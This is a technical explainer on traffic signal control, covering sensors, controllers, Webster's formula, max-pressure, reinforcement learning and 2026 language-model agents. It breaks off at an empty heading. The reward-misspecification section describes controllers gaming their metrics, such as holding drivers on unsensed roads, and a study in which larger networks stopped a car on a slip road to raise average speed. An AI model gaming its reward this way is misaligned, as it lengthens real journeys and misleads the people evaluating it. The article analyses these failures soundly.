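# Agentic AI in city traffic control: how it works, who oversees it and how to evaluate it

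## How does a city traffic system sense, decide and act?

A city traffic control system consists of the sensors, roadside computers, software and staff that a road authority uses to run its traffic signals. Cities first used digital computers for this in the early 1960s. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) counted about 250 such systems around the world by the start of the 1980s. The report, from a British government laboratory, introduced a control method that cities still use. Some planners now describe the newest systems as AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. That software still acts through street equipment of a much older design, which determines much of what any program can do at a junction.

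### Phase, cycle, split and offset

At a crossroads where a main road meets a side road, a phase is a set of movements that get green together, such as both directions of the main road. (British engineers call this a stage. American manuals use "phase" more narrowly, for the timer behind one or more movements, so two American phases can run at the same time.) The cycle is the time in which every phase runs once. Suppose the main road gets 40 seconds of green, then 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds in which every direction shows red. If the side road gets 38 seconds of green and the same 6 seconds of changeover, the cycle is 90 seconds.

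A phase's split is its share of the cycle. National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, a standard American reference, includes the yellow and all-red intervals in the split, so the main road's split here is 46 seconds, or 51% of the cycle.

The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next. If the next junction is 300 metres on and cars travel at 12 metres a second, an offset of 25 seconds lets the leading cars arrive just as the light turns green. Drivers coming the other way who set off when the second junction turns green reach the first one 50 seconds into its cycle, ten seconds after its green has ended, and wait 40 seconds for the next green. One offset rarely suits both directions, so engineers often favour inbound traffic in the morning and outbound traffic in the evening.

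### Sensors

The most common traffic sensor is a loop of wire in a slot in the road surface. A vehicle passing over it changes the loop's inductance, and a roadside amplifier registers that change as a detection. The technology is about 50 years old, according to *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, an article from the Australian professional body AITPM.

A loop's position determines what it can measure. SCATS, an Australian control system of the same generation as SCOOT, uses loops at the stop line, according to the review chapter *Working Principles of Major Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*. A loop there can detect that a car is waiting but can't count the cars behind it, because the first car to stop at the red light covers the loop. SCOOT's designers therefore put their loops at the far end of the street, just past the previous junction. The computer counts cars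 as they enter, adds the normal driving time to the stop line, and estimates how many have joined the queue. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that this estimate goes wrong when a driver parks or turns off halfway, so they added checks. For example, if a queue keeps covering the upstream loop when the model predicts a short queue, the model is probably underestimating its length.

Newer sensors fill some of the gaps. Cameras with image-recognition software can count and classify road users, including pedestrians, though they work less well in glare and heavy rain. Radar measures distance and speed and works in the dark. Phones and cars send back their positions and speeds, and this navigation data covers whole routes without roadside equipment, but only for the vehicles that report. At many junctions, the system still has the least data on pedestrians. It detects them only when someone presses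 the crossing button, which doesn't show how many people are waiting.

### The cabinet and the control room

The detections arrive at a metal cabinet beside the junction. The cabinet contains the signal controller, the computer that times each interval and switches the lights. According to the U.S. Access Board's *Interfacing Accessible Pedestrian Signals (APS) with Traffic Signal Control Equipment*, the controller sends a 12-volt signal to load switches, which power the green, yellow or red circuit at 120 volts. The cabinet also contains a conflict monitor, separate hardware that checks those circuits and can take control of the signals from the controller.

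Many cities link their cabinets to a traffic management centre, where staff watch the network and can override signals or change their timings. The centre also holds the database of controller settings. National Academies Press lists the centre as an optional component, and many signals work without one.

Both roadside controllers and the computers they connect to can make decisions. In SCATS, according to the encyclopaedia article *Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System*, the roadside controller extends, shortens or skips phases, while a regional computer sets targets for cycle, splits and offsets across a group of junctions. SCOOT makes more of its decisions in the central computer. If one of those decisions doesn't reach a junction, the junction uses its stored timings.

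Staff matter even on an ordinary day. Ken McCallum, whom AITPM quotes, argues that an operator's knowledge of which cycle length a place needs at a given hour is better than a measurement, and that SCATS has no substitute for "the real intelligence of the operators".

### From stored plans to adaptive control

The oldest form of control is fixed-time. An engineer calculates the cycle, splits and offsets in advance from average traffic, usually with separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between, and a clock switches between them. According to the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), this method needs no detectors, so detector failures cannot disrupt it, and its predictable greens make neighbouring junctions easy to coordinate. However, the plans do not adjust as traffic changes. Hunt and colleagues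 found that in many towns the traffic counts behind the plans were sparse and months or years out of date. In its classification of signal systems, FHWA says clock-based plans take weeks or months to respond to changes in demand.

Vehicle-actuated control adjusts green times to the traffic detected at the junction. A car on a detector loop places a call, or request, for its phase. Once the phase starts, it runs for at least a minimum green, and each further car that crosses the loop extends it. The phase ends if no car appears within a set gap. If cars keep coming while someone waits on a conflicting approach, the phase ends when it reaches the maximum green. This limits the delay for other road users and stops a broken detector that constantly reports a car from holding the green indefinitely. In semi-actuated control, only the minor movements have detectors, and the main road stays green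 until there is a call for the side road.

None of this accounts for traffic beyond the junction or compares the traffic on its different approaches. Engineers first tried to fix this by using measured flows to select among stored plans. The results were disappointing, partly because changing plans disrupts traffic for two or more signal cycles. A new plan has to run for ten or fifteen minutes to make up for that disruption, and by then traffic conditions may have changed.

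Adaptive control recalculates signal timings from live measurements instead of relying on a library of plans. The government of New South Wales developed SCATS in 1975, and the system now covers more than 65,000 intersections in 218 cities and 33 countries, according to SCATS's *Who We Are*. Work on SCOOT, the Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique, began in 1973, with trials in Glasgow and Coventry. It was designed to make small, frequent changes to the three quantities in its name. A few seconds before each change of phase, the program calculates whether to make the change slightly earlier, on time or slightly later. It recalculates the junction's offset once a cycle, and the cycle length of the whole district at most once every two and a half minutes.

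More than forty years ago, software was already making thousands of traffic-light timing decisions an hour without supervision. In a network of 50 junctions with three phases each and a 90-second cycle, even one decision per phase in each cycle adds up to about 6,000 an hour. About two-thirds of these decisions leave the timing unchanged. The rest move a light by only a few seconds, so the next decision can correct a bad one.

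### The perceive-reason-act loop

Dulko's briefing *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (American Planning Association, January 2026) uses traffic signals to explain to city planners how an AI agent works. The agent repeats three stages, and the output of each is the input of the next.

| Stage | What enters | What the software does | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Live data from road sensors, connected systems and camera analytics | Filters noise, identifies faulty detectors, fills short gaps | Indicators: queue lengths, delays, travel times, pedestrian waits, how well buses keep to schedule |
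| Reason | Those indicators, with the goals, policies and limits people have set | Forecasts the near-term result of several responses and weighs the trade-offs | A chosen response |
| Act | The chosen response | Puts it into effect and checks what follows | Commands to lengthen or shorten a green, change coordination between junctions, or give priority to a bus or emergency vehicle; then fresh measurements |

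The last cell is the feedback step, in which the agent compares the new traffic conditions with its objectives and then keeps, refines or reverses what it did.

The 1981 report describes much the same loop. SCOOT measured traffic, discarded faulty detectors, predicted queues, chose a change, made it and measured again. Dulko mostly adds more kinds of data and goals beyond reducing vehicle delay, such as reliable buses and short waits for pedestrians. Dulko also describes agentic AI in general as built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The briefing's two traffic examples are adaptive signal pilots in Maricopa County, Arizona, and traffic management in Alexandria, Virginia, and nothing it describes in either one depends on a language model. Whether such a loop is enough to make a system an agent depends on how "agent" is defined. Dulko cautions that most current deployments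 of agentic AI are experimental or narrow in scope.

Dulko writes that the agent is to stay within "established safety and policy guardrails", but does not say what they are or which piece of equipment enforces them. This is the vaguest part of the briefing, and the part where an engineer would want the most detail.

### A queue that outlasts its green

Go back to the crossroads with its 90-second cycle and let 40 seconds be the maximum green for the main road. When the light changes, 14 cars are standing in one lane. They leave at 0.5 cars a second, which is the rate implied by a rule of thumb from FHWA: allow three seconds for the queue to get moving and two more for each car. Meanwhile 0.3 cars a second join at the back. The queue shrinks at the difference between the two rates, so the green needed to clear it is

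14 / (0.5 − 0.3) = 70 seconds.

Including the three-second start-up raises this to nearly 78, but the simpler figure is accurate enough here. The queue shrinks by 40 × 0.2 = 8 cars in the 40 seconds available, leaving 6.

One option is to serve those six cars in the next cycle. This does no harm if the 0.3 cars a second was a passing bunch released by the previous signal. If the flow persists, another 15 cars arrive during the 50 seconds without green, so the next green begins with 21 cars in the lane instead of 14, and the one after that with 28. The queue grows by seven each cycle because 27 cars arrive and only 20 get through. At FHWA's average of 25 feet a car, 28 cars fill 700 feet of lane. If the previous junction is 600 feet back, the queue now extends into it.

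The other option is to hold traffic upstream. Suppose the previous signal gives this street less green time, so that cars reach it at 0.2 a second. Now 18 arrive in each cycle, 20 can leave, and the queue slowly shrinks. The nine cars a cycle that no longer arrive are waiting on another street, so this option is good only if that street has room for them. SCOOT's designers made a similar trade-off when they had the program improve coordination on short, congested streets at the expense of longer ones with space to store a queue.

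An engineer could also raise the maximum. To keep pace with 0.3 cars a second, the main road needs green for 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the cycle, which is 54 seconds out of 90. The side road would then get 24 seconds of green instead of 38, and pedestrians would have to cross the main road in that time too.

The arithmetic is easy, but the program also has to predict whether the flow of traffic will last, which is harder because no detector measures that. A wrong prediction in either direction makes someone wait unnecessarily.

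### What the software cannot override

The controller carries out the program's choices only within certain limits. The first is the minimum green, which keeps a light green long enough for drivers to react to it. FHWA gives typical values of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn, and warns that too short a green risks rear-end crashes.

The signal then changes from green to red. In the United States, the chapter *Steady (Stop-and-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* in FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2025) sets the rules for this change. Engineers must set the length of the yellow by engineering practice, and it should last between 3 and 6 seconds. It may not vary from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. The all-red that follows may be lengthened if a sensor predicts that a driver is about to run the light,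 but it may not be shortened except in one left-turn arrangement. A program therefore cannot shorten the yellow to give its queue of 14 three more seconds of green. National Academies Press defines a command to end a phase at a fixed point in the cycle as one that also cannot override clearance times.

The last safeguard is the conflict monitor, which measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and plays no part in timing. If two conflicting greens are live at once, it overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing. It also reacts when an approach that should show red shows no light, and some models detect a yellow that is too short. In Florida, FDOT requires the change to flashing to be immediate, without a clearance interval, and TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red in every direction. Because the monitor checks voltages rather than software, it gives the same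 protection whether the fault lies in a worn switch, a programming error or a badly trained AI model. The monitor can also fail, and in Washington State, WSDOT's *Test Method T 423* (2024) sets out how to test the one supplied with each cabinet.

Some of these limits are easier to change than others. The monitor is a separate device with its own wiring, while the minimum green is a number in the controller's memory that staff at a traffic management centre can change remotely. A program that is only allowed to request phase changes must keep to that minimum, but one with permission to edit the settings can change it, so this protection depends on the access rules.

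Traffic signals can cause widespread congestion even when they all stay within their limits. The limits are meant to prevent collisions between vehicles with conflicting greens. They do not test whether a green is useful, so a signal can send cars into a street that is already full without breaking any of them. Hunt and colleagues describe a "domino" effect in which the queue from one bottleneck backs up into the junction behind it and reduces that junction's capacity. Queues then form on its other approaches, and the congestion spreads over large parts of a town.

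Pedestrians benefit less from the limits than drivers do. The rules set the time allowed for crossing, but a program can lengthen the cycle to move more cars. If the cycle reaches the 90 to 120 seconds that Hunt and colleagues gave as a typical maximum, a person who has just missed the walk signal waits for most of it. *Urban Traffic Control*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), describes SCOOT's measure of success as typically the sum of average queue lengths and vehicle stops, which would not include that wait.

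Signal preemption interrupts the normal signal sequence to give an emergency vehicle a green light. During the transition, it may shorten or skip pedestrian intervals, but conflicting traffic still gets its full yellow. If 28 cars are waiting between an ambulance and the stop line and the street beyond is already full, the ambulance may not be able to move even if the light turns green immediately.

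## How does the software choose which lights turn green?

A program chooses which phase gets green and for how long, within the limits that the roadside equipment enforces. An engineer can calculate the timings in advance with Webster's formula, have the program compare queues every few seconds (max-pressure control), or train it by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Language-model agents can call any of these methods as a tool.

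### Webster's formula

F. V. Webster, of Britain's Road Research Laboratory, looked for the cycle length that minimises average delay at a single junction with fixed timings. His answer was

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y).

C is the cycle length in seconds. L is the lost time per cycle, the seconds around each change of phase when nobody moves. Y measures how much of the junction's capacity the traffic needs. To calculate Y, the engineer takes the busiest lane in each phase, divides its arriving flow by its saturation flow (the rate at which a queue leaves on green), and adds up the ratios.

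FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a guide for agencies with small budgets, suggests 5 seconds of lost time per phase and a saturation flow of 1,900 vehicles an hour per lane. Suppose the busiest lane on the main road carries 760 cars an hour and the busiest on the side road carries 570. Dividing each by 1,900 gives ratios of 0.4 and 0.3, so Y is 0.7. With two phases, L is 10 seconds and C = 20 / 0.3, or about 67 seconds, which FHWA's procedure rounds up to 70. The engineer then subtracts the 10 seconds of lost time and divides the remaining 60 in proportion to the ratios, which gives the main road about 34 seconds of green and the side road 26.

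The University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* explains that a short cycle loses too much of each hour to phase changes, while a long one keeps drivers waiting for their turn. The formula balances these two problems. The shortest cycle that could serve this traffic is L / (1 − Y), or 33 seconds, but it leaves no spare green time, so any chance bunch of cars creates a queue. Webster's optimum is about twice as long.

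Webster's formula gives very long cycles as Y approaches 1, because its denominator approaches zero. If Y rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the cycle grows from 67 seconds to 200. At 0.95 it is 400 seconds, and at 1 the formula is undefined. FHWA advises against using it where demand approaches capacity, and adds that it assumes random arrivals, which are rare on American streets. A signal upstream releases cars in bunches, and the delay estimate behind the formula has no term for that variability, according to *Optimal capacity allocation for heavy-traffic fixed-cycle traffic-light queues and intersections* (2021). One of the proposed replacements, from *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* (2016), can handle heavy traffic. Compared with Webster's formula, it reduced average delay per person by 6% at two-phase junctions and 22% at four-phase ones.

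Even in light traffic, other requirements can make the cycle longer than the calculated result. If pedestrians need a 20-second phase and that phase gets a quarter of the cycle, the cycle must last at least 80 seconds. Coordinated junctions also need a common cycle length, or multiples of it. In FHWA's example, three neighbouring junctions that need cycles of 75, 80 and 110 seconds all run at 110.

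When the queue left at the end of each green keeps growing, minimising delay no longer makes sense as a goal, because the measured delay depends mainly on how long it is measured. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* recommends getting as many cars as possible through the junction and, if the queues still grow, choosing where they will do the least damage. The experts interviewed for that guide generally didn't use timing software for such junctions and instead watched them in person, often for days.

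### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control uses the current queues on both sides of a junction, whereas Webster's formula uses average flows and doesn't account for the street beyond the junction. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of max-pressure control to a 1992 method for radio networks, in which each node compared its backlog of data packets with its neighbours' before choosing what to send. Two groups adapted the method to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013.

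At each decision, the controller calculates a weight for every movement through the junction and adds the weights up by phase:

weight = queue upstream − Σ (turning share × queue downstream)

pressure of a phase = Σ (saturation flow × weight)

The software gives green to the phase with the highest pressure until the next decision. It weights the downstream queues by the turning shares because the cars will split up after the junction. If two-thirds of them will go straight on, where 6 cars are waiting, and one-third will turn into an empty lane, the downstream queue counts as 4 cars.

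Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north–south, with 4 cars queued downstream, and 9 are waiting to go east–west, with no queue downstream. If cars leave at the same rate in both directions, the north–south pressure is 12 − 4 = 8 and the east–west pressure is 9. East–west gets the green light, although fewer cars are waiting, because the road ahead of them is clear.

This works because serving the highest pressure reduces the sum of the squares of all the queues fastest. Moving one car from the queue of 12 to the queue of 4 changes 144 + 16 into 121 + 25, a fall of 14. Moving one from the queue of 9 into the empty street changes 81 into 64 + 1, a fall of 16. This reduction is the core of the proof that max-pressure keeps the network stable under any demand that some other method could handle, without knowing that demand in advance. Stable means that the long-run average number of queuing cars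 stays below some finite limit. That limit may be high, and the proof depends on assumptions that often don't hold on real streets.

| What the theorem assumes | What happens on a street |
|---|---|
| Cars released by one signal join the next queue at once | They need time to drive there |
| A street can hold any number of cars | A full street blocks the junction behind it |
| Each turning movement has its own queue | Drivers going different ways share lanes |
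| A fixed, known share of drivers makes each turn | The shares change with incidents and route choice |
| Some schedule of greens could serve all the demand with capacity to spare | Rush-hour demand can exceed capacity |

The second assumption causes the most serious problem. Suppose 30 cars are waiting to enter a street that is full with 20. The pressure is still 10, which is enough to take priority over the east–west queue in the example, so the software gives the green to cars that can't move. Later versions divide each queue by the number of cars its street can hold, so that a full street downstream brings the weight to zero or below.

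Early versions also ignored the time lost in changing phase. If the software decides every 10 seconds and a change takes 5 seconds, switching from north–south to east–west leaves only half the interval for cars to move. Liu and Gayah, whose work Al Asif and colleagues review, account for this by scaling down the saturation flow of any phase that isn't yet green. This reduces east–west's pressure from 9 to 4.5, so north–south stays green.

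Cars on a quiet side road may wait a very long time, since the road's pressure stays low. Some designers impose a fixed order of phases with a minimum green for each. Others let the controller choose freely but cap the wait between greens. The fixed order is closer to what drivers expect, but free choice produced less delay in most of the studies that Al Asif and colleagues review.

*Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) points out that max-pressure is easy to install gradually, because a junction needs no link to the rest of the network. Max-pressure's results vary from city to city, so a theorem about stability seems a poor guide to which controller will do best in a given place. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026) compared simple controllers in simulations of five German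 cities. Max-pressure got the most traffic through in Karlsruhe and a longest-queue rule did so in Mannheim, but fixed timing did better than either in Stuttgart, Heidelberg and Freiburg.

### Reinforcement learning at one junction

In reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies what the controller can measure, what it can do and what counts as success, and training produces the rule for choosing a phase. At the junction above, the state is what the controller measures when it makes a decision: 12 cars waiting north–south, 9 east–west, and which phase is green. The action is the phase to show for the next 10 seconds. The reward is a score for the result, such as minus the number of cars still queuing. The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, and training adjusts it to get the most reward over time.

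Q-learning, one of the older methods, does this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the total reward to expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. After every action it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Say the current estimate for giving east–west green is −100. The controller tries it, 16 cars are left queuing, and the best value in the new state is −90. With γ at 0.9, the result is −16 + 0.9 × (−90) = −97, slightly better than the estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward −97, to −99.7. After many thousands of such corrections, the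 controller can pick the action with the highest value.

γ also determines how far ahead the controller looks. At 0.9, a queue ten decisions (100 seconds) away counts for about a third of a queue now. A controller with a much lower γ would have little reason to avoid congestion that it causes two minutes later.

A table of values soon becomes too large to be practical. If each of eight movements can have 0 to 30 cars waiting, there are about 850 billion combinations. Deep Q-networks (DQN) therefore use a neural network to estimate the values, while methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust the policy directly. Both have to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, so developers train them in simulators. Performance often drops when conditions differ from the simulated ones.

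Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a PPO controller on a simulated junction with hourly traffic counts from Kuwait. Average delay was 46% lower than with fixed timing and 34% lower than with vehicle-actuated control. The second comparison is more useful because actuated control already responds to traffic. The gains persisted when demand rose or fell by 15%, and when a controller trained on weekday traffic was tested on weekend traffic. The simulation covered only one junction, so it could not show whether the controller would worsen traffic at neighbouring junctions.

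### Many junctions at once

Software that is rewarded only for shortening its own junction's queue can improve its score by sending cars on quickly, regardless of traffic at the next signal. If 10 of its 15 waiting cars move into a street where 20 are already waiting, its reward improves from −15 to −5 and the next junction's worsens from −20 to −30. The same number of cars are still waiting, and if the second street is now full, its queue also blocks cross traffic. Human engineers can make the same mistake, and FHWA warns those who retime a single junction not to move its problem elsewhere.

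Coordination is even harder when the controllers are learning, because while one learns how traffic arrives from its neighbours, they are changing their behaviour too, and its earlier experience goes out of date. A single central controller would avoid this problem, but it would have too many combinations of phases to manage. Ten junctions with four phases each have over a million.

PressLight, a 2019 method, borrows from max-pressure. It trains each junction with the difference between incoming and outgoing traffic as the penalty, so pushing cars into a crowded street does not improve the junction's score. It has become a common reference point, and *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of the two base controllers in its benchmark. CoLight gives each junction its neighbours' traffic data and trains it to decide how much weight to give each neighbour.

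Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CityLight*, scaled the approach up to 13,952 simulated junctions in Beijing. All of them share one policy, so experience at one junction trains the rest. To make that possible, the software describes every junction in the same format: the queue for each phase, the phase now showing and the number of lanes. It adds data on the neighbours, including their distance and the number of connecting lanes. Every 15 seconds the policy picks each junction's next phase. The reward for junction i is

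own reward + 0.2 × (average reward of the adjacent junctions),

where each reward is based on average queue length. In a simulated morning rush hour, 70,459 vehicles finished their trips, against 60,615 with fixed timing and 64,613 with a max-pressure rule adjusted for road length.

Without that adjustment, max-pressure did far worse than fixed timing in one district of 97 junctions, completing 1,215 trips compared with 6,076. Long roads hold more cars, so they kept getting the green light while drivers on short roads stayed stuck. Counting cars per length of road raised max-pressure's total to 5,909. A comparison in which a new method beats "max-pressure" therefore means little unless readers know which version was used.

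The neighbour term in CityLight's reward is weaker than it looks. In the example above, the first junction gains 10 points for moving 10 cars and loses 2 if the second junction is its only neighbour, or half a point if it has four. At any single step, pushing the cars on still raises its reward unless the harm downstream is several times larger than the local gain. Zeng and colleagues found that the term increased completed trips by 1.28%. Most of CityLight's advantage seems to come from other parts of the system, such as the shared policy and the data on neighbouring traffic.

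### Predicting traffic that the signals will change

A green light chosen now serves cars that arrive over the next half-minute or more, so each method includes some kind of forecast. An engineer using Webster's formula assumes that traffic will resemble the period counted, which can be as short as 15 minutes in FHWA's low-cost procedure. Basic max-pressure uses no forecast except the turning shares, but a variant by Gao and Zhang adds measured arrivals to the saturation flow, so a direction with cars on the way gains pressure. In Q-learning, the value of an action is itself a prediction, and a designer can also include forecast arrivals in the state.

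Predictive controllers such as OPAC and RHODES optimise signal timings for the traffic predicted to arrive. They plan a short time ahead, carry out only the first step, then plan again with new measurements. Some recent work combines this with machine learning. In *SelectLight* (2026), a trained policy chooses among plans that predictive controllers generate.

The program can predict the first few seconds fairly easily if the street has an upstream loop like SCOOT's, which registers cars before they reach the stop line. Beyond that, it has to estimate how many cars will enter the street, usually from recent counts and counts at the same hour on earlier days. Al Asif and colleagues note that such forecasts become less reliable as they look further ahead or cover a larger network.

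Traffic is hard to forecast partly because the signals themselves change it. Arrivals a minute from now depend on green lights that haven't yet been chosen at the junction upstream. Drivers also change their routes in response to the signals. Suppose a program forecasts 600 cars an hour on a road and gives the road more green time. The trip gets faster, navigation apps send another 150 drivers an hour that way, and the forecast is wrong because the program acted on it. If the next forecast starts from 750, the road may get still more green time, while the streets that lost drivers appear to need less. However, FHWA's experts reported that cutting a minor road's green time to make drivers go elsewhere usually fails.

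Detector counts can mislead in a similar way. At the crossroads in the previous section, 27 cars arrived in each cycle but a 40-second green let only 20 through. A detector at the stop line counts 20, and would still count 20 if 40 cars were arriving. A program that treats this count as demand will calculate that the green is long enough, however long the queue becomes.

One solution is to include the planned timings in the forecast's inputs, so that the program predicts what will happen under each option. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) does this with a model of the road network learned from data. Such a model needs examples in which the timings varied for reasons other than traffic. If long greens always coincided with heavy traffic, the data can't show which of the two affected what happened next.

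### A better score without a better journey

Reinforcement learning adds its own risk, because the controller is trained to maximise whatever the reward measures. Travellers want shorter trips, but travel time is an awkward reward. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) explains that it depends on more than the signals, and that the controller usually doesn't know where a car is going. Queue length is available at every moment, and ordinary induction loops can measure it, according to *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020).

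Now suppose 40 drivers are heading into a district, and the reward is minus the number of cars queuing on streets with sensors. If the controller lets everyone in and they all queue on those streets, the reward is −40. If it holds 25 of them at a red light outside the district, on an approach road without sensors, the measured queue falls to 15 and the reward rises to −15, even though all 40 drivers are still waiting.

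The same gap can make a controller look better than it is in a research paper. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* points out that a controller can show a lower average travel time inside the network by admitting fewer vehicles, without serving demand any better. Its main measure therefore counts time from each vehicle's scheduled departure. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also counts time spent waiting to enter, as well as trips that never finish.

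In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that software controlling cars, rather than signals, exploited a flawed reward in a traffic simulation. On a motorway with a slip road, they rewarded high average speed as a stand-in for short commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the average commute took longer. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, so tests on a smaller model would not have revealed the problem. A signal controller can have much the same effect by keeping a quiet side road on red.

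There is still a good argument for using queue length. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) includes a proof that minimising it is equivalent to minimising travel time. Each car adds one second of delay for every second it queues, so queue length added up over time is total waiting time. This holds only if the count includes every waiting car for as long as it waits. The count leaves out the 25 drivers on the unmeasured road, and it can also leave out cars because of how waiting is defined. In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020), a car counts as waiting only below 0.1 metres a second. A car creeping along at 0.2 metres a second would take more than eight minutes to cover 100 metres and would never be counted.

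Even a correct queue total can also hide unfair delays, because a lone car on a side road adds one to the queue whether it has waited ten seconds or ten minutes. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) adds each lane's accumulated waiting time to the penalty, so the penalty for keeping a driver waiting grows with the wait. Setting the weight on that term means deciding whose delay should count, which no training algorithm can do. Al Rafi and colleagues found that when a city's objective gave more weight to emissions, safety or fairness than the training reward did, controllers trained on that reward performed worse than one trained directly on the city's objective.

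## What changes when AI agents run the whole control cycle?

The methods in the previous section choose which phase gets green, but people do much of the work around that choice. They notice that a crash has blocked a lane, work out which settings are now wrong, write a new plan and check whether it helped. Several systems from 2026 pass some or all of this work to software that their developers call agents. How much harm a mistake can do depends largely on what the agent is allowed to change. An agent that adjusts one setting of a conventional controller can do less damage than one that rewrites the signal timings of a whole district.

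Researchers have given large language models four different roles. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses one to adjust the settings of a conventional controller. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) uses one to review the controller's choice before the lights change. *Autonomous Traffic Signal Optimization Using Digital Twin and Agentic AI* (Jan, Syed and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to explain what other software has chosen. In *TrafficClaw* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the plan itself, as computer code.

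| Role of the language model | Simulated area | Compared with | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts settings | One junction | The same controllers without a language model | Not reported |
| Reviews each choice | One junction (results are placeholders) | Fixed-time, actuated and predictive control | Not reported |
| Explains only | 12 invented junctions | A fixed 60-second cycle; reinforcement learning | Not reported |
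| Writes the plan | Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn | Standard methods such as Webster's formula; reinforcement learning; other language-model agents | 10.37 s per reasoning episode, 114.11 s per rollout |

### Adjusting a conventional controller

Max-pressure control multiplies each queue by the lane's saturation flow, which engineers set in advance. If a crash blocks the lane, that number is wrong. In the earlier max-pressure example, the east–west direction had a pressure of 9 and north–south had 8. A crash on the east–west road leaves its pressure at 9 or more, so the controller keeps giving green to cars that can't move. Cities usually deal with this by sending a police officer to work the lights by hand. Wei and colleagues have a language model correct the number instead, in five steps:

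1. At regular intervals, the system takes in a description of the incident: its time, location and type. Wei and colleagues assume that this description already exists, for example from camera software or from drivers' reports in a map app.
2. The system searches a database built from old incident reports. Each entry links an incident to its effect on traffic, and that effect to what the controller should do. The search first finds incidents with similar descriptions, then adds entries with similar effects, because a crash and a set of roadworks can both close a lane.
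3. The language model receives the junction's layout, the incident and the retrieved entries. It works out which lanes are affected and gives each lane a weight, along with its reasoning.
4. A second call to a language model, the verifier, checks whether the lane's assumed capacity has moved in the right direction, whether the weights have changed by a suitable amount, and whether the right lanes have changed. The answer passes only if it meets all three tests. The system then adds the case and the verdict to the database.
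5. The conventional controller chooses phases with the new weights until the next update.

In the published algorithm, the controller receives the new weights even if they fail the verifier's check. The verdict helps only when a similar incident happens again. Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter to future work.

The paper gives two reasons for not letting the language model control the lights directly. The model can state false things confidently, and it is too slow for phase changes, which need a response in under a second. Lane weights are less urgent, but the paper doesn't report how long the model took to produce them or count the time before anyone reports the crash.

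In one test, roadworks closed a lane. With cases retrieved from the database, the model set the lane's weight to 0. Without them it chose 0.5, and with a shorter prompt 0.7. A weight of 0.5 only delays the green for the blocked lane. In the example above, it cuts the east–west pressure to 4.5, so north–south gets the green. But the blocked queue keeps growing, and at 17 cars its pressure is 8.5, so east–west gets the green again if north–south is still at 8.

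Wei and colleagues simulated an hour of heavy morning traffic in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with a crash blocking one approach. With the language model and its database of cases, average delay under max-pressure fell from 305.51 seconds to 232.33, or 24%. Without the database, it fell to 262.81, so the model alone accounted for about 43 of the 73 seconds saved and the retrieved cases for the other 30. With roadworks, the delay fell by only 4%.

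In a repeat of the crash test with a predictive controller, the full system reduced delay from 215.88 seconds to 185.28. Even without a language model, the predictive controller did better than max-pressure with one. In this test, the choice of ordinary controller mattered as much as adding AI.

The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, a rule that sets a closed lane's weight to zero once an operator has entered the lane's number. Such a rule would probably do as well when a lane is fully blocked. The argument for a language model is stronger for incidents that no rule covers. Wei and colleagues tested two of these by leaving them out of the database.

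In one incident, elderly pedestrians walking at 0.7 metres a second had to finish crossing while their light was green. Under max-pressure alone, 29.73% did. A language model with only a basic prompt lowered the rate to 16.22% with ChatGPT-4o and 4.05% with DeepSeek-V3. The full system raised it to 97.97% and 84.46% with the same two models, and to 98.65% with both when the incident was repeated. With the predictive controller, however, DeepSeek-V3 got only 39.86% across on its first attempt.

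The other new incident was an ambulance. In heavy traffic, its average delay was 97.6 seconds under max-pressure control without a language model. On the first encounter, the full system cut that delay to 5.2 seconds with DeepSeek-V3 but only to 71.0 seconds with ChatGPT-4o.

The second encounters repeat the same incident, so their strong results mainly measure whether the system can use its own notes. For an unforeseen incident, the first attempt matters most, and its quality varied widely with the language model and the controller. Newer models have since replaced both language models tested and may do better.

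### Reviewing and explaining

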